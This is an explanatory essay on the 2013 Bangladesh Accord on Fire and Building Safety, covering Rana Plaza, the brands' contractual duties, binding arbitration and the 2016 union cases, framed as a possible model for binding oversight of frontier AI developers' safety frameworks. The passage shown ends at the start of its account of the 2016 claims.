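# Binding arbitration of industry safety agreements: the Bangladesh Accord and its possible use for frontier AI developers

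## What was the Bangladesh Accord, and what does arbitration mean?

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between clothing companies and trade unions. The companies promised to open the Bangladeshi factories that made their clothes to independent safety inspectors, and to make sure the factories fixed any problems the inspectors found. Clothing companies had made safety promises before, but the Accord changed who judged whether they had kept them. Either side could take a dispute to arbitration, a private procedure in which judges chosen by the parties give a binding decision that a court can enforce.

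A company that promises safety usually judges its own compliance. It writes the policy, interprets it in hard cases, and reports the result. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually do the same. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and the developer usually decides whether it has followed that policy. The Accord is a useful comparison because its signatories agreed by contract to let outside arbitrators judge compliance, without waiting for a government to act, and because the unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016.

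### The collapse of Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Savar, an industrial suburb of Dhaka, with shops and a bank on the lower floors and five garment factories above them. Graham Dunning, one of the three arbitrators who heard the unions' claims, describes its collapse in his lecture *The Bangladesh Accord*. The upper floors were illegal and had no building permits. On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in the reinforced concrete columns, and a municipal official ordered the building closed. The fact managers still called their workers in the next morning, with threats about overtime pay. At about half past eight, the power failed. Generators on the roof started, their vibration broke a corner column, and the building collapsed almost at once.

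Counts of the dead differ slightly. The UN Global Compact's *Rana Plaza Factory* gives 1,132, Dunning gives 1,134 "or possibly more", and the International Accord (2023), which runs the Accord's successor agreements, gives 1,138. About 2,500 people survived with injuries. Five months earlier, a fire in another Dhaka garment factory had killed more than a hundred people.

Two factories in the Rana Plaza building had been audited under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an industry programme for checking labour standards. The audits flagged no workplace safety risks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. *More for show than safety*, by the human rights organisation ECCHR, reports that the German certification company TÜV Rheinland visited Phantom Apparel, a producer in the complex, a few months before the collapse and described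 the construction quality as good. ECCHR acknowledges that structural soundness may have been outside the auditor's brief, although the audit report commented on it anyway.

### Who signed, and what they promised

The Accord is dated 13 May 2013, nineteen days after the collapse. Two global union federations, IndustriALL Global Union and UNI Global Union, signed it two days later in Geneva. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories included 40 brands and retailers and eight Bangladeshi unions, and 220 brands had signed by July 2015. The German government had hosted the negotiations. Dunning identifies the tipping point as the signature of H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladesh's garment exports. Most big American retailers stayed out, and many of them joined a rival scheme without arbitration.

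Neither the factory owners nor the government of Bangladesh was a party to the Accord, so the contract could not oblige a factory to do anything. Every duty fell on the signatory brands (the clothing brands, retailers and importers that signed), and most of the duties were to require something of a supplier. The brands did not own the factory buildings, and their main leverage over a supplier was the choice of whether to order from it again. A frontier AI developer making promises about its own models, by contrast, already controls them.

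How much a brand owed depended on how much it bought from a factory. Each brand sorted its suppliers into three tiers:

- Tier 1 factories had to account for at least about 30% of the brand's yearly production in Bangladesh by volume. They received inspections, repairs and fire safety training.
- Tier 2 took in the brand's other major or long-term suppliers, with inspections and repairs. Tiers 1 and 2 together had to reach about 65% of volume.
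- Tier 3 was for occasional or one-time orders, and for factories where the brand's orders made up less than 10% of output. It could hold no more than about 35% of volume, and its factories received only a limited first inspection for high risks.

A brand that bought a million garments a year therefore had to buy at least 650,000 from factories with full repair duties. Brands sorted their own suppliers into tiers, so without the cap on Tier 3, a brand could have placed most of its suppliers in the tier with the lightest duties. As a second safeguard, if the first inspection showed a Tier 3 factory to be high risk, the brand had to treat it as Tier 2.

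An independent Safety Inspector, rather than the brands, decided what counted as unsafe. A Steering Committee appointed the inspector, who could not be working for any company, union or factory. The committee had up to three union seats, up to three company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Under Article 8 of the Accord, it could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or the publication of reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. A brand that ran its own good inspection programme could ask the inspector to count it towards the Accord's work, but every factory still needed at least one visit from staff directed by the inspector.

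Reports went to the factory's management, its worker representatives, the brands and the committee within two weeks of an inspection, and to the public within six weeks, together with the factory's repair plan if it had one. The committee also had to publish a single list of all the supplier factories, but it kept confidential which brand bought from which factory, and how much. An outsider could therefore learn that a factory was behind on its repairs but not whose clothes it made, which must have reduced public pressure on any one brand.

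Article 12 contains the contract's central obligation. If the Safety Inspector found that a factory needed repairs to meet building, fire and electrical standards, every signatory brand that had listed the factory as a supplier had to require it to make them on a schedule that was "mandatory and time-bound". The dated list of repairs came to be called a corrective action plan, and carrying it out is called remediation. If a supplier would not take part, Article 21 required the brand to give notice, then issue a warning, and finally stop doing business with it.

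On its own, that last duty could have led brands to drop unsafe factories and move their orders elsewhere, leaving the buildings as dangerous as before and the workers short of work. Several other articles reduced that risk. Article 22 required brands to negotiate commercial terms that made it "financially feasible" for Tier 1 and Tier 2 factories to do the repairs, and allowed brands to help through loans, joint investment or direct payment. Article 23 committed them to keep ordering from those factories at no less than the old volumes for the first two years, so long as the business remained commercially viable and the factory met their requirements. Brands also had to require suppliers to keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed a factory, and to respect workers' right to refuse to enter a building they had good reason to think unsafe.

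Some of these duties are easier to check than others. An engineer can visit a factory and see whether it has put in a fire door by the date in its plan. Article 22 contains no figure, and anyone judging whether a brand had met it would need to look at prices, order volumes and probably the factory's accounts.

The brands also paid to run the programme, each in proportion to the volume it bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over the five years. Article 24 applies this cap to funding for the committee, the Safety Inspector and the training, which came on top of a brand's other obligations. The contract put no cap on the brands' duty to make repairs affordable. Dunning describes the organisation this money supported as a small secretariat in Amsterdam and around 200 people in Bangladesh, including engineers, trainers and case handlers.

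### How arbitration works

Under Article 5, a party that disagreed with the Steering Committee's ruling on a dispute could appeal to arbitration. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency that runs an arbitration centre, arbitration requires the consent of both parties. They usually give it in advance, through a contract clause covering future disputes, and neither can then withdraw on its own. A brand that signed the Accord in 2013 had therefore already agreed to arbitrate a claim that a union might bring years later, possibly about a factory the brand was not yet buying from.

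That advance consent separates arbitration from mediation, which WIPO's *Guide to Arbitration* describes as a continuation of the parties' negotiations with help from a neutral person. A mediator can propose a settlement, but either party can reject it. An auditor reports on conditions, but even an accurate report does not by itself oblige anyone to act. At Rana Plaza, the auditor's client was a member of the industry's own compliance scheme.

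A lawsuit ends in a binding decision and does not need the defendant's consent, but choosing where to bring it is difficult. Dunning quotes the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, as saying that Bangladesh's courts were not independent and that contract enforcement there was inefficient, though one think tank's index is weak evidence about a whole legal system. A union federation based in Switzerland and a retailer based in, say, Sweden would also each have had reasons to avoid the other's home courts, and arbitration let them choose a neutral forum.

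The parties also choose the procedure, and most adopt a ready-made set of rules, such as the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which come from the UN's commission on international trade law. Under the version that applied to the Accord cases, UNCITRAL (2010), the claimant sends a notice of arbitration and the other side has 30 days to respond. The tribunal has three arbitrators unless the parties agree on a different number. Each side names one, and those two choose the third, who presides. If they cannot agree within 30 days, an appointing authority (a person or body the parties have accepted for this purpose) chooses. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that the unions and the brands failed to agree on a presiding arbitrator. The Secretary-General of that court, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, appointed one.

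After that, the process is much like a trial. The parties exchange written claims and defences, and the tribunal can order them to hand over documents and can appoint its own experts. Hearings are private unless the parties agree otherwise. If a party stays away, the tribunal may continue and decide on the evidence it has. Its decision on the claim is called the award, and only two of the three arbitrators need to agree on it. The award is final and binding, it must give reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and in principle the loser pays the costs. The rules also require the tribunal to follow the terms of the contract, so arbitration does not make a vague promise more precise.

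Every arbitration has a seat, the place whose law governs it and whose courts supervise it. Those courts are the ones that can set an award aside. The arbitrators need not meet at the seat. In the Accord cases, the parties chose The Hague as the seat, but the first meeting with the tribunal took place in London, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

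Dunning calls the whole mechanism orthodox commercial arbitration, and that seems right. Companies use the same process for disputes over cargoes and construction contracts. The Accord was unusual because it let a union bring a claim against a brand over the safety of workers the brand did not employ.

A tribunal cannot seize a bank account, so the winner needs a national court to do that. The 1958 *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, known as the New York Convention, obliges courts to help (the Centre for International Law publishes the text). Article II requires a court to send the parties to arbitration if one of them sues in breach of a valid arbitration agreement and the other objects. Article III requires courts to enforce awards from other countries on terms not substantially harsher than those they apply to domestic awards. WIPO counts more than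 165 member states. If a German retailer lost a case with its seat in The Hague and refused to comply, the unions could take the award to a German court.

That court could refuse enforcement on only a few grounds. The retailer could try to prove that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that the retailer had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, or that the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. It could also try to prove that the award went beyond the dispute submitted to arbitration, was not yet binding, or had been set aside or suspended by a court at the seat. The German court could also refuse if German law did not allow arbitration on the subject, or if enforcement would offend public policy. It could not refuse merely because the tribunal was mistaken about the facts or the meaning of the contract. The main drawback of consenting to arbitration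 is therefore that a brand may have to obey an award it thinks is plainly wrong.

The Convention may not cover safety agreements in every country, because Article I lets a state apply it only to disputes from relationships that its own law treats as commercial. Whether a contract between retailers and unions about fire exits is commercial could be argued either way. The Accord's drafters did not settle the question, writing that the Convention would govern awards "where applicable".

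## Why did some clothing companies sign and others refuse?

Unions and labour groups had offered clothing brands much the same contract more than a year before Rana Plaza collapsed, but only two signed it. Most of the companies that signed the Accord in May 2013 had therefore already turned the idea down once, and some other companies turned it down a second time.

### The 2012 memorandum

The fullest account of the drafting is *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two labour groups that took part. It begins in February 2010, when a fire at a Dhaka sweater factory killed 21 workers. Unions and labour groups drew up a list of demands, including expert inspections and public reports, and met the big buyers twice that year with little result. Less than two weeks after the second meeting, a fire killed 29 people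 at a factory that sewed for Gap, Target and PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger.

In April 2011, a dozen retailers and brands met in Dhaka to consider a contract that would have required each company to report fire hazards publicly, pay factories more so that they could afford repairs, and contribute at least $500,000 over two years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Major retailers failed to agree on fire safety* (2012). On the second day, Walmart's director of ethical sourcing said that many factories would need extensive changes and that it was "not financially feasible" to pay for them. The meeting ended without any company agreeing to the contract.

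The labour side kept talking to PVH and Gap, and later to the German retailer Tchibo. PVH signed a memorandum of understanding on 15 March 2012. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) quotes its provision for "binding and legally enforceable arbitration", although companies often use such memoranda as loose statements of intent. PVH Corp. (2012) announced a two-year programme under a chief inspector and committed up to $1 million. The programme would start only when at least three other well-known brands had signed. That condition protected PVH from carrying the programme alone, but it also meant that other companies could keep the programme from starting by waiting to sign.

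Gap discussed the memorandum for more than a year and contributed to its text. In October 2012 it withdrew and announced its own plan. Gap would hire a fire safety inspector, lend suppliers up to $20 million for safety improvements, and provide up to $2 million for workers displaced by the repairs, according to Reuters' *Gap to implement fire safety plans in Bangladesh* (2012). Even allowing for most of this being loans, Gap was offering far more money than PVH. Its plan gave unions no role and no right to enforce anything, so Gap seems to have objected more to a binding agreement than to the expense.

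Tchibo had signed in September, but the memorandum still needed two more companies. No others signed, even after the deadly fire at Dhaka's Tazreen factory that November. Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and the Swiss retailer Migros instead proposed a separate industry programme with no binding way to settle disputes.

### Three weeks in 2013

Before Rana Plaza collapsed on 24 April 2013, brands, unions and labour groups had arranged to meet in Geneva on 29 April to see whether they could merge the two proposals. Those present set up a committee to write a joint text by 5 May, but it soon became clear that the committee would not agree on the unions' main principles. On 5 May, the two global union federations issued their own revision of the 2012 agreement, now called the Accord, and asked companies to endorse it by 15 May.

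The revision made several concessions to the companies. The old text had required a brand that dropped an unsafe factory to move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh if possible. Early signatories got this duty removed on condition that they accept a five-year programme instead of a two-year one. They also won a six-month limit on how long suppliers had to keep paying wages during repairs, and a choice of ways to help fund the work. The labour groups, which had been parties to the memorandum, became witnesses. The revision kept binding arbitration. The contract could be produced in three weeks because the labour side had been working on its terms for three years.

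H&M announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty companies followed within hours or days. Carrefour and Tesco, which had backed the non-binding programme in December, were among the early signatories. H&M's decision probably mattered because a brand that pays for safer factories can lose business to a rival that doesn't. Dunning argues that companies accepted the cost partly because their competitors were accepting it too, and H&M was the biggest buyer among them. H&M would also now require repairs at factories it shared with other brands, whether or not those brands signed. The timing does not prove that H&M caused the rush, because the deadline was two days away and some companies were presumably about to sign anyway.

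The Accord had 67 company signatories by 4 July, more than 100 by November (Greenhouse, 2013, *Major Retailers Agree to Inspection Standards in Bangladesh*), and eventually 220. Investors and others representing $1.2 trillion in assets had called on major retailers to sign, and eight Democratic senators had pressed American companies to reconsider. Universities had more direct influence over some firms because they license companies to make clothing with the universities' names on it. By 2014, Duke, Cornell, Georgetown and many others required those companies to join the Accord (University of California, 2014).

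### The case for refusing

The National Retail Federation, the largest American retail trade group, led the opposition. Claims Journal's *Groups Divided on Bangladesh Safety Overhauls* (2013) reports that the federation called the Accord "one-size-fits-all" and complained that it took large sums from companies without accounting for how the money was spent. Johan Lubbe, a labour lawyer whom the federation put forward, said that the text was too vague to sign and would make retailers liable for the failures of factories they did not own. He thought the parties should resolve the uncertainty while drafting rather than leave it to arbitrators.

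Lubbe's criticism of the drafting had some merit. The Accord did not say how much brands owed towards repairs or which country's law governed the contract. A company's lawyers therefore could not tell it how much it might have to pay a supplier, or which law a tribunal would apply.

Retailers also feared being sued at home. In the United States, one lawsuit (a class action) can cover thousands of claimants, and outside funders may pay for it. Dunning says companies feared liability for breaking the Accord and, separately, for the harm done by a disaster like Rana Plaza. If a factory burned down, the victims' lawyers could use a retailer's signature as evidence that it had taken responsibility for the building. Gap said it could not join without a provision protecting it from unlimited liability.

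Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* points out that the arbitration clause covered only disputes "arising under" the Accord, which apparently excluded claims over injuries to third parties. An injured worker could not have used the clause to take Gap to arbitration. But the clause's narrow scope did not stop anyone from suing in an American court, which was the retailers' main worry.

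The legal fear was probably sincere, but it also suited companies that had other reasons to stay out. Scott Nova, a labour rights campaigner, told the US Senate that PVH, Abercrombie & Fitch and American Eagle Outfitters had all signed, and they faced the same courts as Gap. These companies may have judged the risk differently, or had less to lose than Walmart, which used 279 factories in Bangladesh. But Walmart's recorded objection in 2011 was to the cost of repairs. The Business of Fashion's *How to Avoid Another Rana Plaza*, a retrospective from a decade later, adds that some brands thought the Accord took away too much control over their supply chains.

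### A rival contract without unions

On 10 July 2013, 17 North American retailers, including Walmart, Gap, Target, Macy's and J.C. Penney, launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. They pledged $42 million for worker safety and more than $100 million in loans and other financing for factory owners, according to Chain Store Age's *North American retailers offer Bangladesh safety plan* (2013). By November, the Alliance had 26 members.

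The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety was also a contract, and some of its terms were demanding. Its *Members Agreement* required every factory supplying a member to be inspected by July 2014 and the largest importers to pay twice the Accord's maximum fee. It differed from the Accord mainly in who made the decisions and who could enforce them.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Companies and unions | Companies only |
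| Inspectors | A Safety Inspector appointed by a committee with union and company seats | Each member chose from a list approved by experts whom the Alliance's board had approved |
| A factory found to be dangerous | The brand had to require repairs, and stop buying if the supplier refused to take part | Each member developed its own approach |
| Paying for repairs | Brands had to agree terms that made repairs affordable | Members could offer loans if they wished |
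| Highest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Claims over a breach | Either side could go to arbitration | Members waived all claims against each other, and outsiders had none |

Members promised not to buy from any factory that the member itself "has deemed to be unsafe", which left the judgement with the buyer. The only way to enforce a member's promises was through the Alliance's own bylaws, which let the board expel a member by a two-thirds vote, so a retailer that paid its fees but neglected a dangerous factory answered only to the board. Leaving early was expensive. A company that resigned within two years owed the rest of its five years' fees, and the full five years came to $5 million for the largest importers.

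Clean Clothes Campaign's *Safety scheme GAP and Walmart only 'empty promises'* objected that no worker representatives had signed the agreement, so no party to it had an interest in enforcing it. The contract supports that objection, but weak enforcement does not show that the promises were empty. The Alliance reported that 428 of its factories had finished all the material repairs in their plans by the end of 2018. The Accord and the Alliance also agreed on joint inspection standards in November 2013. By then they disagreed less about what made a factory safe than about who could enforce a company's promises.

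### Dunning's conditions, and the companies that met them and refused

In his lecture, Dunning lists the circumstances he thinks made the Accord possible. The collapse was sudden, public and terrible. Reporters found Western labels in the rubble, and a petition aimed at the big brands gathered 900,000 signatures in less than a month. Companies could see that the pressure was unlikely to fade. The company side included enough large international firms for them to compete on equal terms. The unions had the money and standing to negotiate a contract and later to hire a major law firm to enforce it. The danger was concentrated in one fairly small country, the world's second-largest garment exporter.

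Nearly all of Dunning's conditions also held for Walmart and Gap, which bought from the same country, had famous names to protect, faced the same unions and saw the same building collapse. The conditions may have been necessary for the Accord, but they were clearly not sufficient to make a particular company sign. His list also omits two things that seem to have mattered: the draft agreement that the labour side had ready, and the legal system in a company's home country, which he discusses elsewhere in the lecture as the reason American brands stayed away.

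*Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021) used US customs records to identify companies that imported clothing from Bangladesh, and compared those that joined the Accord or the Alliance with those that joined neither. Companies with consumer-facing brands, publicly listed companies and larger importers were more likely to join. Companies based in the United States were much less likely to join, especially the Accord, though the study counted 22 American companies among the Accord's signatories.

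These results support Dunning on public pressure, but they show that the pressure falls unevenly within an industry. A private company that sells unbranded T-shirts has little reputation to lose. It also benefits if other companies' money prevents the next disaster, because shoppers may judge everything labelled "Made in Bangladesh" together. Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American garment imports from Bangladesh to members of either scheme. The true share may be higher, since customs records do not always reveal the final buyer, but companies still competed on less equal terms than Dunning suggests. The finding about American companies is equally consistent with fear of lawsuits and with a difference in corporate culture, the explanation Ahlquist and Mosley emphasise.

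Disney responded in a third way, by deciding not to produce in Bangladesh at all. Because the problem was in one country, it was practical to inspect the factories, but buyers could also easily avoid the problem by producing elsewhere.

### Oil spills and forests

Dunning's lecture was about whether the same model could work for environmental disputes. He splits this into whether arbitration suits disputes of public interest and whether the conditions for an agreement exist. He says the Accord has already shown that arbitration suits such disputes, as long as the parties can write their standards in "sufficiently certain contractual language". That is a little too confident, because both cases settled before his tribunal could rule on whether a brand had broken its promises.

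On the second, he finds a precedent in shipping. In 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. Tanker owners responded with a voluntary contract, TOVALOP, to pay for cleaning up spills up to a limit, and oil companies set up a fund for costs above that limit. TOVALOP covered half the world's tanker tonnage when it took effect in 1969 and 99% by 1972. Dunning notes that it had no system of inspections and repairs to prevent spills, and no counterparty like the unions to enforce it.

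TOVALOP reached almost all of its industry, which the Accord never did, and it limited liability, which is what Gap had wanted. The limit alone may not explain why so many tanker owners joined, because governments were negotiating treaties on oil pollution at the same time, and Dunning thinks the owners probably preferred regulating themselves to being regulated. The treaties eventually replaced the shipping schemes, which ended in 1997. Clothing brands had no comparable reason to hurry, because Bangladesh's government showed little sign of regulating the factories strictly.

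Forestry looks less promising to Dunning. It has active campaign groups and many corporate promises. One investigation he cites found that 447 of 718 companies had made 760 commitments to reduce deforestation, but a fifth of these were dormant, meaning their target dates had passed with no reported progress. Binding contracts might help, but Dunning finds it hard to imagine a single event in forestry that would draw as much attention as Rana Plaza did.

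## What power did the Accord give an outside arbitrator?

In May 2013, Gap announced that it was ready to sign the Accord with one change, to how the parties would resolve disputes. Hensler and Blasi (2013), in *Making Global Corporations’ Labor Rights Commitments Legally Enforceable*, report that Gap wanted removal from the programme to be the only penalty for ignoring an arbitrator's order. They wrote for the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour rights group that supported the Accord, and objected that removal would free a company from its promises.

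Article 5, the clause Gap wanted to change, is four sentences long. It let an arbitrator make orders that courts could enforce, but it left out several things the parties would need to start an arbitration.

### From petition to court order

A dispute under Article 5 began with a petition to the Steering Committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either party could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process". If the loser refused to comply, the winner could take the award to a court in the loser's home country. Hensler and Blasi note that every company that had signed by June 2013 was based in a country that belonged to the New York Convention, which already required that country's courts to enforce foreign awards.

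The Steering Committee added procedures in two documents, the Governance Regulations of 24 September 2013 and the Dispute Resolution Process of 10 April 2014. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) quotes the relevant parts of both. Judith Levine was the tribunal's secretary in the 2016 cases. Both documents adopted the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules. Under the Governance Regulations, the committee would agree unanimously on a panel of at least three arbitrators, and the two sides would eliminate names until one remained. The Dispute Resolution Process allowed the committee or either party to send a dispute to arbitration. The deadline for doing so was 60 days after the committee's decision, according to letters quoted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017).

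It was unclear whether these documents bound anyone. Arbitration requires consent, and the committee wrote the procedures after the brands had signed the Accord. Article 4 of the Accord provided for a governance regulation to "develop the activity" of the committee, which falls short of permission to rewrite the arbitration clause. When the unions relied on the two documents in the 2016 cases, the brands argued that the documents were "different from (and incompatible with)" Article 5. Levine and Ambast also doubt that a tribunal could have used them to fill the gaps.

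The unions had a reasonable reply, because companies held as many voting seats as unions on the committee that adopted the procedures. In one of the 2016 cases, committee members disagreed about whether the brand had broken the Accord, but the committee restated its "clear view" that the dispute process bound every signatory. However, that statement could not by itself give the committee the authority to make the process binding.

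### Who could complain about whom

Article 5 covered only disputes between parties to the Accord. A union could therefore bring a claim against a brand, and a brand could bring one against a union or another brand. The unions had promised so little that brands had almost no grounds for a claim against them. A brand that was paying for repairs at a factory might have wanted to bring a claim against another buyer there who was paying nothing, but unions brought both of the publicly known cases.

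*Testimony of Scott Nova* (Nova, 2014) lists four labour rights organisations as witnesses to the Accord. Neither these organisations nor the factory owners could bring a claim of their own. If a buyer's prices were too low to cover repairs, the factory could not enforce Article 22, although the article's purpose was to make repairs affordable for it.

A garment worker could not start an arbitration. Under Article 18, she could report a danger confidentially to the Safety Inspector. If the inspector then ordered a repair and the brand did nothing, a union could bring a claim, provided it had the money and thought the case worth pursuing.

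### The inspector, the committee and the tribunal

Under the Accord, the Safety Inspector decided what was unsafe. Levine and Ambast list problems from the inspection reports, including critically high stress on columns, roofs without bracing, cracks in the structures supporting floors, and corroded columns. The tribunal's three lawyers in The Hague would have been poorly placed to judge these problems. Article 12 mostly spared them from having to, because it obliged a brand to require the repairs "identified by the Safety Inspector as necessary". The tribunal could therefore ask whether the inspector had listed a repair, what date the plan gave, and what the brand had done about it, and did not need to decide whether the building would have stood up without the repair.

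This works only if the brand cannot challenge the inspector's findings before the tribunal. The Accord had no procedure for appealing them, so a brand that thought a column was safe would have had to persuade the inspector.

A tribunal could still face engineering questions in a dispute over deadlines. Article 12 required schedules to allow "sufficient time" for major renovations, so a brand could argue that nobody could have finished the work by the deadline. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 1* (2017) records that the tribunal in the 2016 cases provided for expert reports and for questioning the experts. The tribunal would also have had to judge for itself whether a brand's commercial terms made repairs affordable, because the Accord had no financial equivalent of the Safety Inspector.

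The Steering Committee made the first ruling on whether a brand had broken the contract. In each of the 2016 cases, it asked one company member and one union member to investigate. They met the brand, exchanged documents with it and reported to the full committee. Committee members knew the industry and could settle some points faster than a tribunal would have. In one case, they agreed that a brand was responsible for repairs at any factory that was on its active list within 30 days of the factory's inspection, even if the brand bought through an importer or agent.

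But the committee's members were interested parties. Company members judged a fellow company, on charges brought by the union members' side. Article 4 made the ILO's representative a neutral chair but did not specify whether the chair should break a tie. According to *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* (Desierto, 2017), the chair repeatedly declined to vote in the 2016 cases, and the tribunal first had to decide how the lack of a committee majority affected the unions' claims.

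The tribunal made the final decision on what the contract required, but how freely it could do so depended on the meaning of "appeal". A court of appeal often accepts the lower court's findings of fact and looks for mistakes. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame, warned on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog in May 2013 that Article 5 might similarly limit arbitrators to reviewing the committee's errors of law or fact.

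The tribunal rejected that reading in 2017. Desierto quotes its conclusion that the signatories must have expected arbitrators to have "the full fact-finding and law-deciding authority of standard arbitral processes". Arbitrators could therefore gather their own evidence and decide the whole dispute again. The committee was an industry body without legal training, and it had three weeks, which the tribunal considered enough time for a serious first look but far too little for a full arbitration. The tribunal's reading seems the only workable one, since a committee with three weeks would rarely produce findings detailed enough to review.

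### An invented case: the weak columns

Suppose a six-storey factory in Dhaka sews shirts for a German retailer, which lists it as a Tier 2 supplier. In March 2014, the Safety Inspector's engineers find that the ground-floor columns are overloaded. The corrective action plan gives the factory until 30 September to strengthen them, at a cost of about $150,000. The deadline passes with no work done. The owner says he cannot afford it. The retailer keeps ordering shirts at the old price, sends no warning and offers no money.

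The factory never signed the Accord, so the unions must show what the retailer did wrong. Three articles are relevant:

- **Article 21** gives them the easiest claim. The retailer had to start warning the supplier "promptly", and it has sent nothing.
- **Article 12** is nearly as strong. The retailer had to require the repair on the plan's schedule, and a buyer that keeps ordering in silence after the deadline has hardly required anything. Had it sent stern letters, the claim would be closer, because the article obliges a brand to require repairs and does not expressly make it guarantee them.
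- **Article 22** is the hardest to prove. Offering no money is not a breach in itself, since a brand could also meet this duty by paying high enough prices. The unions would need evidence that the factory could not afford $150,000 on the terms it had.

For the Article 22 claim, the tribunal could order the retailer to produce its contracts and price records, but the factory is not a party and might refuse to share its accounts. If the factory also made clothes for four other brands, the retailer could argue that those brands should have paid more, and the Accord did not divide repair costs among a factory's buyers.

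The unions file their petition on 2 February 2015, so the committee has until 23 February to decide. The retailer gives the two investigators a report from its own engineer, who thinks the columns are fine. The investigators can set the report aside, because judging the columns was the Safety Inspector's job. One company member votes with the unions, and the committee finds against the retailer by four votes to two.

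The retailer ignores the committee's ruling. Alford noticed that the New York Convention covers arbitration awards and that a committee's decision is probably not one, so the winner might have to appeal just to get an award that a court would enforce. Article 5 lets "either party" appeal, so the unions can do this even though they won, and they have until 24 April.

If the tribunal agrees with them, it must then decide what to order. The Accord did not list remedies. Hensler and Blasi thought that an award could make a company help pay for safety features such as emergency exits. In the 2016 cases, the unions asked for a declaration that the brand had broken the Accord, repair costs paid into escrow (an account held by a neutral third party), hazard pay for the workers, legal costs and interest. In the invented case, the tribunal could declare the breaches and order the retailer to start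 the warning process. If the Article 22 claim succeeded, the tribunal could plausibly also order some or all of the $150,000 to be paid into escrow.

Hazard pay would be harder to obtain. None of the Accord's articles mentions it, so the unions would have to claim it as compensation. Contract damages normally make up for the claimant's own loss, and a union federation in Switzerland loses no money when a factory in Dhaka has a weak column. The law governing the contract would determine whether the federation could recover money for workers who were not parties. No tribunal under the 2013 Accord ever ruled on these remedies.

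The tribunal could not order the factory to strengthen its columns. It also could not protect anyone quickly, because if the unions used their full 60 days, there would probably be no tribunal until the summer of 2015, more than a year after the inspection. Article 11 provided another route for emergencies. If an inspection found a "severe and imminent danger", the Safety Inspector had to tell the factory's management, the workers' representatives and the signatory unions immediately, and direct a repair plan.

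### What the clause left out

Alford published his criticism of Article 5 on 15 May 2013, the day the global union federations signed the Accord. He was on their side and had argued for years that arbitration could protect human rights in supply chains. But he thought an experienced arbitration lawyer should have reviewed the clause first.

Alford found the reference to the UNCITRAL Model Law especially odd. The Model Law is a template that countries adapt and pass as their own arbitration statutes, and he had never seen a contract use it as a set of procedural rules. It is easy to confuse with the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which the same UN commission produced. Hensler and Blasi described arbitration under Article 5 as governed by the commission's "rules".

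The mistake mattered most if the two sides could not agree on a presiding arbitrator, or if a brand refused to take part. Article 5 did not name an appointing authority to step in in either case. Levine and Ambast explain that the Model Law could not fill this gap because it leaves each country to choose an authority when it passes its own version, whereas arbitration rules often provide a default one.

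That would have been manageable if Article 5 had named a seat. If the seat had been in the Netherlands, for example, the parties could have looked to Dutch law for who appoints a missing arbitrator. Alford pointed out that without a seat there was no obvious court where the unions could ask for an order compelling a brand to arbitrate. Under the Model Law, a tribunal can choose the seat itself, but only after it has been formed. A determined brand could have used this gap to stall, and the unions might have spent months looking for a judge willing to intervene.

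The lack of a specified governing law was less likely to stop a case, because a tribunal could choose the law once it was appointed. But it made cases slower and their outcomes harder to predict. In the 2016 cases, the brands argued for Bangladeshi law and the unions for Dutch law. The brands' lawyers wanted at least two weeks to consult colleagues in both countries before arguing even the preliminary issues. The Governance Regulations specified Dutch law, but only for disputes about the regulations themselves.

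Arbitration lawyers call a clause "pathological" when its defects may prevent it from working. Alford concluded that Article 5 was probably not pathological, and guessed that the parties would "muddle through". They did so in the 2016 cases, where the two sides agreed on the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, a seat and an appointing authority. The 2018 version of the Accord filled most of the gaps in the earlier text.

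But the brands did not have to be so cooperative. One told the tribunal that the defects in Article 5 could "potentially render it unworkable", and agreed to arbitrate "for the purposes of the current dispute only". The unions had a contractual right to arbitration, but under the 2013 text they needed some help from the accused brand, or from a court, to get a tribunal appointed.

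## What happened in the arbitrations of 2016 to 2018?

IndustriALL and UNI, the two global union federations that had signed the Accord, started an arbitration against one fashion brand in July 2016 and against another that October. Both brands denied breaking the Accord but settled, one for $2.3 million. Before the settlements, the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims, and it decided how much the public could know about them and how to handle a dispute over hundreds of factories. It never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord.

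### The claims and the timetable

The unions accused both brands of failing to require suppliers to finish repairs by the deadlines in their corrective action plans, in breach of Article 12, and of failing to agree terms that made the repairs affordable, in breach of Article 22. They sought a declaration of breach and two large payments, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2017) describes. Each brand would have to put into escrow the estimated cost of every repair still unfinished on the date of the award, and give hazard pay to everyone who worked, or had worked, in a factory that had missed its deadlines.

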